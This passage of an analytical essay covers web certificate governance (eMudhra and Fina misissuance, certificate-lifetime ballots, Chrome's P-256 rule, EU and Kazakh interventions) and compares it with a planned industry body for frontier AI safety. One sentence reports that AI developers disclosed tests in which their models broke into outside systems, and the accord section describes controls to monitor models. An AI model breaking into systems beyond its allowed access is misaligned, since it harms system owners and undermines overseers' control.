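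eMudhra's report does not name InCommon, but it describes the main customer under G1 as a university federation in North America, and anoni.net infers that the two are the same. If so, many universities had to replace their certificates twice in about a month. eMudhra could have spared them the second move by sending them directly to another CA, since it had already announced its exit six days before it reported the first one.

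### Why some users were protected so much sooner

Chrome and Firefox acted within hours mainly because their makers had years earlier built a way to block certificates remotely. When the report arrived, the makers only had to add entries to a list that the browsers were already downloading. Software without such a list needed a new version, which every user or administrator then had to install. Microsoft, for example, issued a separate update on 26 October for Windows computers that were not connected to the internet.

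The decision was also easy to make quickly. The proof was conclusive, and no website used the intermediates, so Google and Mozilla could block them at once without disrupting any sites. If the weak keys had belonged to an intermediate that served millions of sites, blocking it would have caused browser warnings on those sites. Chrome's two-hour response is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it would act against a CA as large as Symantec was.

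The browsers reacted quickly once the mistakes were discovered, but discovery was very slow. Both CAs' mistakes were in public view, but nobody ran the right search. A program that tested new certificates for guessable keys could have caught eMudhra's in the first week, and a simple alert for 1.1.1.1 would have exposed Fina's first misissued certificate.

In Fina's case, Chrome, Firefox and Safari users were protected before anyone found the certificates, because those browsers had never accepted Fina. Most people use the root store that comes with their computer or browser, and few would know that Edge accepted a CA that Chrome rejected.

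### Penalties short of removal

Fina and eMudhra also raise the question of whether a vendor could limit the damage a weak CA can do without removing it. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, an essay by a former engineer at a CA, argues that root programs rely too much on a choice between full trust and none. CAs that revoke certificates late usually have to file another incident report and face no further consequences. The essay proposes three restrictions, which a vendor would lift once the CA had improved:

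- The vendor could shorten the maximum lifetime of the CA's certificates, which was 398 days when the essay appeared, to 180 days, then 90, then 30 and finally 10. A faulty certificate would then soon expire even if the CA failed to revoke it.
- It could bar the CA from issuing extended validation certificates, which CAs tend to replace especially slowly because customers often install them by hand.
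- It could limit the domains for which the CA can issue certificates. A national CA might be confined to its own country's domain, and a CA with a bad record might lose the right to issue for .com, .net and .org.

Shorter certificate lifetimes would have helped with Fina. Let's Encrypt's certificates for numerical addresses last about six days, and Google's last at most ten. With a limit like that, the certificates from May would have expired months before anyone reported them. But Microsoft would have had to impose the limit, since it was the only one of the four vendors that trusted Fina. Shorter lifetimes would not have helped with eMudhra's weak keys, because anyone with a signing key can make a new certificate every day. A restriction on domains would have reduced that danger, but only in software that enforced it.

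Google's first plan for Symantec also relied on shorter certificate lifetimes, but it would have let the company keep checking applicants itself. Google later chose full removal instead. Shorter lifetimes might work better for a CA that is slow to revoke certificates, as Entrust was, than for one whose checks nobody trusts.

Some of these penalties would be close to removal in practice. Few businesses would buy from a CA that couldn't issue for .com, so a large CA might lose most of its customers anyway, and those customers would have to switch without the clear deadline that removal provides. Somebody would also have to decide when to impose and lift each restriction, and the root programs have few staff. The essay says that its author doesn't know enough to say which domains a restricted CA should lose, and that not everyone shares its low opinion of extended validation.

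The essay also claims that browsers will probably not remove a CA unless it is actively malicious. It cites Entrust as a CA that suffered no consequences for late revocation, but Chrome and Firefox removed Entrust in 2024, though nobody had accused it of malice. The threat of removal is therefore more credible than the essay suggests. However, the removal came four years after Entrust first promised to reform, and a browser vendor could have limited the lifetimes of Entrust's certificates in the meantime.

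## Certificate lifetimes and European law: who sets the browsers' rules and who can overrule them

In September 2019, every browser vendor that voted in the CA/Browser Forum backed a proposal to limit certificate lifetimes to about 13 months. Most CAs opposed it and it failed, but Apple imposed the limit on its own the following year, and Mozilla and Google followed. In December 2026, Google announced without any vote that Chrome would stop trusting a common type of CA key. Governments have also tried to influence whom browsers trust. A 2024 European law requires browsers to recognise certificates from state-approved CAs, and Kazakhstan pressed its citizens to install a root certificate, which browsers then blocked.

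### The ballot of 2019

Long-lived certificates save website owners work, but they also let mistakes last longer. In 2019 a certificate could last 825 days. A CA could also issue a new certificate based on a check of the applicant that was up to 825 days old, so a faulty check could affect users for four and a half years. Ryan Sleevi of Google, supported by Apple and Let's Encrypt, proposed cutting both periods to about a year.

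In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), Sleevi gave other reasons for shorter certificate lifetimes. A domain name can change hands while its previous owner still holds a valid certificate for it. Revocation was a poor remedy, because checking each certificate with its CA slows browsing and can reveal which sites a person visits. Some CAs had backdated certificates to escape new rules, and a shorter maximum lifetime would limit what they could gain by doing so.

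All seven participating browser vendors voted for the proposal. The CAs voted 11 for and 20 against, so it had 35 per cent of their votes and needed two thirds. The vendors had split on an earlier ballot, which Helme recalls in *Ballot SC22*. Google and Mozilla supported that one, Microsoft and the Chinese browser maker Qihoo 360 opposed it, and Apple sat it out.

In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why Entrust voted no. Entrust, DigiCert and GoDaddy had polled their customers, and 82 per cent of the 3,850 organisations that replied opposed the change. About three quarters of Entrust's respondents replaced all their certificates by hand. Bailey complained that members of the Forum had dismissed and even ridiculed the customers' comments, and proposed a committee that would include website owners.

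The polls were the closest that website owners came to having a vote. They are good evidence that owners disliked the idea, but they don't settle whether it was right, because owners would do the extra work while much of the protection would go to their visitors, whom nobody polled. Bailey made a stronger objection, that the browser vendors had not provided a comprehensive analysis of the security benefits.

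### Apple imposes the limit anyway

In early 2020 Apple told the Forum that its devices would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans*, the limit applied to certificates issued from 1 September under the roots that Apple installs on its devices. A company running a private CA for its own network could still choose longer lifetimes.

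Apple could impose the limit alone because a website normally shows the same certificate to all its visitors. A site with a new two-year certificate would have worked in Chrome on Windows but produced warnings on every iPhone. Few site owners would accept that, so CAs had little reason to keep selling longer certificates even before Mozilla and Google adopted the limit.

Apple also left CAs unsure what would happen if they ignored the limit. In *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Santoni (2020), of the Italian company Aruba, wrote to Apple that CAs understood a longer certificate would breach Apple's root policy, although Apple had not said so in its public notice. The difference mattered to CAs because a certificate that fails in Safari mainly inconveniences the customer who bought it, while a policy breach goes on the CA's record.

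The episode changes how to read the Forum's voting record since 2013, in which 156 of 192 ballots passed and CAs blocked the browser vendors only four times. The vendors blocked 11 proposals that CAs supported, and those defeats were more final because CAs cannot impose rules on browsers. Grindal and colleagues describe a similar outcome for Certificate Transparency, which some CAs resisted in 2014 because it would slow issuance. The browser vendors went ahead, and the CAs gradually accepted it.

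### The vote for 47 days

Apple's Clint Wilson proposed a much larger cut in 2025, with the support of Google, Mozilla and the CA Sectigo. This time he sought the Forum's approval first. Members voted from 4 to 11 April, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted for it. The new rules took effect on 16 May (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025), but the lifetimes will fall in stages.

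| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Who decided |
|---|---:|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months | The Forum, in the first Baseline Requirements |
| April 2015 | 39 months | The Forum, in the same document |
| March 2018 | 825 days | The Forum, by a vote in 2017 |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple, followed by Mozilla and Google |
| March 2026 | 200 days | The Forum, by the vote of April 2025 |
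| March 2027 | 100 days | The same vote |
| March 2029 | 47 days | The same vote |

The vote also reduces how long a CA can rely on an old check that somebody controls a domain, from 398 days to 10.

Six CAs that had voted against 13-month certificates in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, now voted for 47-day ones. Three other former opponents, among them Entrust, abstained. They may have concluded that opposition was pointless, but the new schedule was also easier to accept because it gave customers almost four years to automate. The 2019 proposal would have taken effect within about seven months.

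Shorter lifetimes need not cost CAs money either, if they sell subscriptions. SSL.com's *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* now includes a note that the company has issued 198-day certificates since March 2026, and that customers' annual terms and bills stay the same. The vote result doesn't show whether CAs voted for these reasons or out of resignation.

### Chrome drops P-256 keys

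There was no vote on the decision of 3 December 2026 about P-256 keys. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on a CA key of this type. The rule applies to the keys of CAs, including intermediates, not to the website's own key. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) points out that a site can therefore keep its own P-256 key if every CA above it uses another type, and that a site with a different key may still need a new certificate.

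Google would ideally like the replacements to come from CAs that meet CNSA 1.0, a list of cryptographic methods from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It also encouraged, but did not require, website owners to replace their own P-256 keys and to encrypt traffic with a method that resists quantum computers.

Google said it had contacted all the CAs that use affected keys, but did not mention a ballot or a period for public comment. It has consulted more openly on other changes. In the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*, Google publishes ideas before they become rules. One was a plan to remove roots after seven years. Google extended the limit to 15 after CAs objected and it studied how long new roots take to become widely accepted. Google also reserves the option there of putting a rule in Chrome's policy alone when the Forum is not the right place for it.

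Google may have had a good reason to hurry. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) reported that US agencies had warned the day before that recent discoveries disclosed by AI companies affected some cryptography in current use. But the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency said there was no immediate threat. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Mozilla was also moving away from the standard by 4 December.

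Google presented its decision as part of the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. That doesn't fully explain it, because the larger elliptic-curve and RSA keys that will replace P-256 would not withstand a powerful quantum computer either. As Martin noted, Google did not say why it had singled out P-256. If the reason was an unpublished weakness, weeks of open debate might have helped attackers find it. But CAs and website owners have to pay for the change and can't judge whether it was necessary.

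Google's rule caused more work for its own CA, Google Trust Services, than for Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer. Cyber Security News Report found that signal.org's certificate came from a Google intermediate with a P-256 key. On the day of the announcement, Google Trust Services advised customers against using two roots that lead to such intermediates, made RSA certificates under another root its default and planned to limit issuance from the affected chains. Let's Encrypt said that its comparable CA keys were already of a longer type.

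Google does not seem to have planned the change far ahead. Google Trust Services' *August 2025* (2025) announced to customers that many Google services would switch from RSA keys to elliptic-curve keys, the family that includes P-256, in the second quarter of 2026. Chrome's new rule doesn't cover those services' own keys, but within months of the switch Google's CA was recommending RSA again for certificates.

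The shorter certificate lifetimes that came out of the earlier disputes made the deadline more realistic. Many sites would have had no routine renewal before March if certificates had still lasted 825 days. One reason Wilson gave for the 47-day limit was that a flaw in a cryptographic method can appear without warning, and shorter lifetimes help the web replace the method.

### Europe obliges browsers to recognise approved certificates

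Governments take part in the certificate system on the browser vendors' terms and, in Mueller's account, do not rule it. Several run CAs, but of the large root stores that Grindal and colleagues compared, only Microsoft's trusted certain Dutch, Saudi, Swedish, Swiss and Thai government CAs. According to Serrano and colleagues, Microsoft's policy limited government CAs to government domains and their own countries.

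The European Union has challenged this arrangement by law. A 2014 regulation allows national supervisors to approve a CA as "qualified". The CA can then issue qualified website certificates, which name the organisation behind a site as well as its domain. But browsers did not have to accept this approval, so a qualified CA still needed a place in each root store. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise the certificates and display the organisation's name.

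The Commission wanted users to be able to see who ran a website. The proposal also appealed to European CAs that depended on a few American companies for their place in the market. But in 2019 Chrome and Firefox had removed company names from the address bar, because research suggested that users rarely noticed them.

In November 2023 several hundred scientists signed an open letter against the draft. Mozilla, Cloudflare and the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt joined a similar industry protest. Any trusted CA can sign certificates for any site, so they warned that a member state able to place a CA on every browser's list could intercept traffic throughout the Union, as could anyone who broke into that CA. The draft also barred browsers from adding mandatory requirements beyond the EU's own, which might have prevented Chrome from requiring these CAs to log their certificates.

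The Commission denied that the law would enable surveillance. But the critics' argument did not depend on any European government intending to spy, because an intruder had taken over DigiNotar despite Dutch state supervision.

The final law, Regulation 2024/1183, entered into force on 20 May 2024. It kept the duty to recognise qualified certificates and display the identity in them, and the ban on extra mandatory requirements. A browser vendor may take "precautionary measures" against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a breach of security or loss of integrity. It must then notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's owner. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificates' qualified status, it asks the vendor to end the measures.

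The negotiators answered the critics mainly in the preamble, which says the duty does not affect browsers' freedom to protect web traffic and authenticate domains with the technology they think best. This is consistent with the articles if "recognise" means only that a browser must accept a qualified certificate as evidence of who runs a site. The browser could then use its own root store to decide whether the connection is secure. Courts can use a preamble to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, so the browsers' freedom is less certain than it would be if the articles stated it.

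The European standards body ETSI has since published a specification with two ways to apply the rule. In the first, a site's ordinary certificate also serves as its qualified one, so the CA must satisfy both the EU and the browsers. In the second, the site has two linked certificates. The browser uses the ordinary one to secure the connection, under its usual rules, and reads only the organisation's name from the qualified one. Chromium's developers have written code for the second method. This method gives a state-approved CA much less power than the scientists feared, because a false qualified certificate could mislabel a site but could not by itself let anyone intercept its traffic.

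Removing a qualified CA for conduct like Entrust's could still cause a dispute. Entrust's missing link and broken promises were not a security breach, so they would be a weak basis for precautionary measures. A browser vendor would probably have to argue that the preamble allows it to drop the CA for secure connections as long as it keeps displaying the names in the CA's qualified certificates.

### Kazakhstan's interception root

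Kazakhstan's government tried to bypass the root programs. Users can add a root to their own devices, and browsers normally respect that choice, partly because many companies add one to inspect traffic on employees' computers. In July 2019, Kazakh internet providers told customers to install a government root and began intercepting some connections in the capital. The University of Michigan's Censored Planet project found that the interception targeted at least 37 domains, including Google, Facebook and Twitter sites.

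The method resembled the attack on Iranian Gmail users in 2011, except that the government did not need to break into a CA. People who had installed the root would see a normal page while the government read their traffic. Those who had not would get a warning or might be unable to open the site.

The government stopped after about three weeks and called the operation a test. On 21 August, Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the root even on devices whose owners had installed it. Kazakhstan tried again with a new root in December 2020, and the three companies and Microsoft blocked that one too.

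In doing so, the vendors overruled both a government and a setting that users had formally chosen. The decision is easy to defend, because people had installed the root under pressure and many could not have known what it allowed. But it also carried little risk for the vendors, since Kazakhstan had little power over American companies. The EU, by contrast, can fine companies that depend on its market. The browser vendors publicly opposed its law but did not announce that they would defy it.

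### Google as judge and competitor

Neither Apple in 2020 nor Google in 2026 needed the consent of website owners or users, who have no vote in the Forum. Grindal and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of the people who attended the Forum's meetings came from American firms.

Google is the most powerful vendor. According to figures that Serrano and colleagues cite, Chrome accounted for 68 per cent of desktop browsing in January 2019, and Microsoft's browsers came second with about 10 per cent. A CA might survive removal from Firefox, at least for a while, but it could hardly sell website certificates that fail in Chrome.

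Google Trust Services competes with the CAs that Google evaluates for Chrome, so Grindal and colleagues are wrong that browser vendors "do not participate in the CA market". Other vendors have ties to CAs too. Microsoft runs one, Apple had one that relied on Symantec's roots, and two Mozilla employees helped start Let's Encrypt.

Their claim that vendors would gain nothing by excluding a CA unfairly is more convincing. Google Trust Services does not charge for its certificates, so Google would earn little from a rival's former customers. The P-256 rule also suggests that the Chrome team is willing to inconvenience Google's own CA. Google also cannot place that CA in other vendors' root stores. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, a notice about Mozilla's root store, lists both Google's and Amazon's roots among those whose permissions Mozilla would reduce. Mozilla is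 not a fully independent check, though, because most of its income has long come from Google's payments for search traffic.

Google's double role could matter more in the rules it writes for everyone than in its decisions to remove particular CAs. Chrome requires new CAs to automate, and short lifetimes make manually installed certificates less attractive. Both policies improve security, but they also suit a free, automated CA like Google's and hurt companies that charge for manual service. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each consideration influenced Google. Serrano and colleagues concluded that concentrated power among the root programs had arguably contributed to some incidents, and warned of conflicts of interest. The P-256 rule is a fairly easy test of Google's impartiality because it applies to every CA at once. The test would be much harder if Google Trust Services had a record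 like Entrust's and the Chrome team had to decide whether to remove it.

Besides pointing to the limits of national governments, Grindal and colleagues defend private control by arguing that the companies that run the system understand its technical trade-offs better than legislators do. The history of certificate lifetimes gives this argument some support. The polls suggest that website owners would have kept two-year certificates if they had been able to vote in 2019, and replacing the P-256 chains by March would then be much harder.

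That is an argument against giving each affected group a veto, but not against making vendors explain their decisions. The consultation on the age of roots shows that CAs can improve a rule without the power to block it. They could because Google had published its proposal and reasons in advance, which it did not do for P-256.

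## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: developers regulating themselves

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a private body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set safety rules for frontier developers, including themselves. They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can put a broker out of business because federal law requires brokers to belong to it. No law would require AI developers to join the new body, and the companies have not said what it could do to a developer that broke its rules.

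Google decides which CAs Chrome trusts. Under this plan, it would be one of the companies that had to follow the rules.

### From a proposed regulator to a private plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called for an American-led body to test the most powerful models before their release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved itself, they would have to take part to release a model in the United States.

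Hassabis expected AI companies to provide most of the money, because the body would need leading researchers and a lot of computing power. Three days after the proposal appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

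According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Most of these details come from unnamed people close to the talks, so the companies may still change them.

Without the government, the plan lacks the second half of Hassabis's proposal. Three companies can agree to submit their own models for testing, but they can't make testing a condition of release in the United States for anyone else.

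### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

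*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The mention of hacking was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models got into outside systems.

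The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which overlaps with the planned Authority's work.

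The government has since become more involved. On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. Later that month the task force told developers to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", a line quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them as follows:

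| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

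The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for them to apply, and possibly before the Authority exists to certify the auditors. DigiNotar passed its audits even though an intruder could take over its network with one weak password, so it matters what the auditors are asked to check.

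Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a "giant loophole". Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would profit if auditors had to be accredited. But the question is fair, as the incomplete audit of Symantec's partner CrossCert showed. Certifying auditors is probably the most useful of the Authority's reported tasks, since the accord relies on auditors without defining who is qualified.

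The accord also differs from the CA system in who acts on an audit. Browser vendors use a CA's audits to decide whether to keep trusting it. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the developer's own board. An independent committee may well take the findings seriously, but it can't make the developer lose its customers, as a browser vendor can by distrusting a CA.

### How FINRA controls brokers

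*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, explains how FINRA works and argues for a similar body for AI. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and runs to make binding rules for itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, supervises it. Every American brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities, and more than 3,000 have. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

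FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the treatment of customers. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA needs the SEC's approval before it can make major changes. That approval follows a period of public comment and often takes a few months. The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

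FINRA's staff inspect members and investigate suspected violations. They can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The law doesn't let a barred firm keep trading as a non-member.

Supervision has not prevented scandals. Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud from inside a brokerage firm, and FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers only afterwards. In 1994, researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC, as supervisor, responded by requiring more outsiders on self-regulators' boards. The planned Authority would have no supervisor to make such a correction.

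### How much of this the Authority would have

| | FINRA | CA/Browser Forum and root programs | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Voluntary, but CAs must follow the Forum's rules to stay in browsers | Voluntary unless a law changes that |
| Rule-making | FINRA, under SEC supervision | CAs and browser vendors vote; vendors can add their own rules | Developers; voting rules not announced |
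| Inspection | FINRA's own staff | Auditors whom the CAs pay, the vendors and the public | Auditors whom the Authority certifies |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension, permanent bars | Partial or full removal from a root store | Not set out |
| Who can shut a firm out of the market | FINRA, backed by federal law | Each browser vendor, for its own users | Nobody so far |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None | None planned |
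| Appeal | SEC, then federal courts | None guaranteed; Google decides at its "sole discretion" | Not announced |

The plan's biggest weakness appears to be that the Authority has no enforcement powers, but its standards could still work if some other powerful firm required developers to follow them. The CA/Browser Forum has no enforcement powers either, and its rules matter because the browser vendors enforce them.

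The more serious difference is who votes. Browser vendors, which do not depend on selling certificates, vote in the Forum and can impose a rule that CAs have voted down, as Apple did with 13-month certificates. The Authority, as described so far, would resemble a Forum made up only of CAs. If most of its members voted against an expensive safety test, nobody could overrule them.

CAs' incident reports are also public, which let volunteers challenge Entrust. The companies have not said whether developers' reports would be public. There are good reasons to keep parts of them secret. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that tests of unreleased models will produce findings that matter to national security, and that a body with access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies. A full account of how a model helped somebody design a pathogen could also be dangerous. But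 developers could leave out the dangerous details and still publish when a failure happened, what caused it and whether they had fixed it.

Precise rules are also harder to write for AI models than for certificates. Software can check a certificate against hundreds of rules in seconds, and the answer is the same whoever runs the check. There is no comparable test for whether a model is safe. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that models outgrow the standard tests, that published results often leave out how uncertain they are, and that a safety certification loses its meaning once the developer changes the model. A developer accused of breaking a rule would therefore have more room to argue than Entrust had over a missing link.

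### Who would play the browser?

Suppose a developer released a model without completing the required tests of whether it could help with biological weapons. In a similar example from Thomas, a supervised self-regulator could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law, and the supervising agency could sue if the self-regulator failed to act. The private Authority could expel the developer and tell the public why, but the developer would still have its model, computers and customers.

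A CA would lose its customers when browsers stopped accepting its certificates, not when it left the Forum. Similarly, expulsion from the Authority would harm a developer only if some firm outside the membership cut off something the developer needs.

Cloud companies are the obvious candidates, because they rent out the computers on which many models run. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is itself a founder of the Authority. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so each would lose money by cutting off its own partner. They could more easily refuse a small developer in which they had no stake. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord. A cloud company also has little hold over Google, Meta or xAI, which run their own large data centres.

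Nvidia did sign, and it sells chips to most of the industry. But it can refuse only future orders, and the chips a developer already has will keep working. Google also designs its own chips. Nvidia might not be willing to refuse orders, either. Two weeks before the signing, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible".

Apple is more like a browser vendor than any of these companies is. It controls what iPhone owners can install, wants them to feel safe, and did not help found the Authority. It could refuse an expelled developer's app, but people could still use the model on the developer's website, and companies that connect their own software to the model would be unaffected.

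Business customers and insurers might have more influence over time. According to Thomas, after decades of failure, insurers have recently reduced their clients' losses from hacking by requiring simple precautions, such as a second login step and prompt software updates. An insurer could charge more to cover a bank that used a model from an expelled developer. This penalty would be milder and slower than a browser warning, and it would not require one company to act as judge.

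None of these firms has offered to enforce the Authority's rules, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can agree to refuse to deal with a firm. At present, the US government could do the most to make expulsion a serious penalty. It could buy AI only from members in good standing, or even adopt Hassabis's idea of making the tests a condition of release. It would then take on much of the role that federal law gives the SEC, the role the administration could not agree on in the summer.

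### What the developers know, and how fast they can act

Thomas's first argument for self-regulation is that developers understand their models better than any outsider. Much of what a regulator would need to know is secret or exists only as employees' know-how. A government agency would also struggle to match the salaries these employees can earn, while an industry body could pay market wages and borrow staff from its members.

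Critics accept much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations also regards people who can test frontier models properly as the scarcest resource, and finds that they increasingly work for private companies. But it objects to letting the companies pay for writing the rules as well. It compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. It proposes that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment.

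That is a sensible division, though somebody would have to find the outside money. FINRA can rely on industry fees because its members can't stop paying them without leaving the business, whereas the Authority's members could quit over a rule they disliked and stay in business. With perhaps a dozen members, the Authority would lose a significant share of its budget if even one large contributor left, and its staff would know this when they wrote the rules.

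Expertise also doesn't guarantee that a company will find its own mistakes. In 2015, Google could correct Symantec's internal investigation only because the evidence was in public logs. Evaluators of AI models today need each company's permission, which usually covers one release at a time and requires them to promise secrecy. If the Authority gave its certified auditors a right to see members' models, it would improve on this even if it had no power to punish members.

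The second argument is speed. Thomas thinks that legislation can't keep up with AI, and that FINRA's two procedures show how a private body can change its rules in days or months. CAs and browser vendors have also moved reasonably quickly. Their Baseline Requirements took effect 15 months after the first public draft. But the same speed would let the Authority loosen its rules. The SEC can reverse a bad change by FINRA, whereas nobody would have the power to stop the Authority if it weakened a test because its members were in a hurry to release new models.

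Developers have been under that kind of pressure. Thomas reports that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models because competitors were "blazing ahead" without one, and that OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. Most of the big developers already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group that coordinates work on risks. The Forum could never make binding rules, so its failure to prevent these retreats isn't strong evidence against the Authority. But Thomas's solution to the competitive race is compulsory membership, so that no developer loses business by obeying a rule its rivals ignore. The Lawfare article is therefore a much stronger argument for the supervised body Hassabis proposed than for the private one the companies are now planning.

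Defenders of the private plan can argue that it is a start, as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said of the White House accord. A voluntary body could try out its tests and train its auditors, and Congress could make membership compulsory later. The rules for CAs also began as a voluntary agreement, but the companies that could make them compulsory took part from the beginning.

### Would it shut out smaller developers?

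In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs rules but objected to letting those companies write them. The companies might, for example, require tests that only a very large company can afford, or a long wait before each release that a smaller competitor could not survive.

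Cohere competes with the companies it was criticising, but the Forum's history gives Gomez some support, since the Forum grew out of a plan by established CAs to get rid of cheap certificates. That plan failed, and Let's Encrypt later gave away certificates of the same basic type. Let's Encrypt needed browser vendors to accept its certificates, and the vendors had strong reasons to want cheap encryption on as many sites as possible. A small AI developer would have no equally powerful ally inside the Authority.

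Thomas replies that the danger is smaller in AI than among small brokers, because developing a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and complying with rules would add little to that. Thomas would also apply the rules only to companies above certain thresholds, for measures such as computing power, revenue or research spending, and would let newcomers object to unfair rules during a public comment period.

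This answers the complaint for companies that are far below the frontier or already at it. It is less helpful to a company trying to catch up on a much smaller budget, which would reach the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. The public comment period would also come from the law Thomas proposes, and the private Authority might not have one.

Open-weight developers publish the trained model itself, so anybody can download it and run it on their own computers. A rule requiring developers to monitor how people use their models, or to be able to switch a model off, would be fairly easy for OpenAI to follow and impossible for an open-weight developer. The Authority might have a real safety reason for such a rule, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. But the rule would also remove some of the cheapest competitors of the Authority's founders.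 If most of the directors came from outside the industry, as at FINRA, it would be easier to believe that safety was the reason.

The Authority's lack of enforcement powers weakens this objection, because the Authority can't keep anybody out of the market as long as membership has no practical consequences. It could if governments, insurers or large customers began to insist on its approval. A developer that failed to get approval would then be worse off than a barred broker, who can at least appeal to the SEC and the courts.

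### Why not a law?

Other critics think private rules are not enough, however well the companies design them. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was insufficient for AI. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

The practical reply is that some private rules may be better than none while Congress has not agreed on a law and Trump opposes one. The libertarian Cato Institute, which generally prefers private solutions to regulation, was fairly positive about the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged it "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing AI unanswered.

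Thomas believes a supervised self-regulator could break the deadlock. Safety advocates would get binding rules, and the industry would help write them and could get one national standard instead of differing state laws. That view was optimistic in April 2026 and looks more so now, since the draft executive order met opposition inside the administration before Congress had considered the idea.

A private body might also make a law less likely, because legislators could cite it as proof that the industry had the problem under control. Something similar happened with certificates in the 1990s, when private contracts won out over state licensing and CAs went about a decade with almost no common rules.

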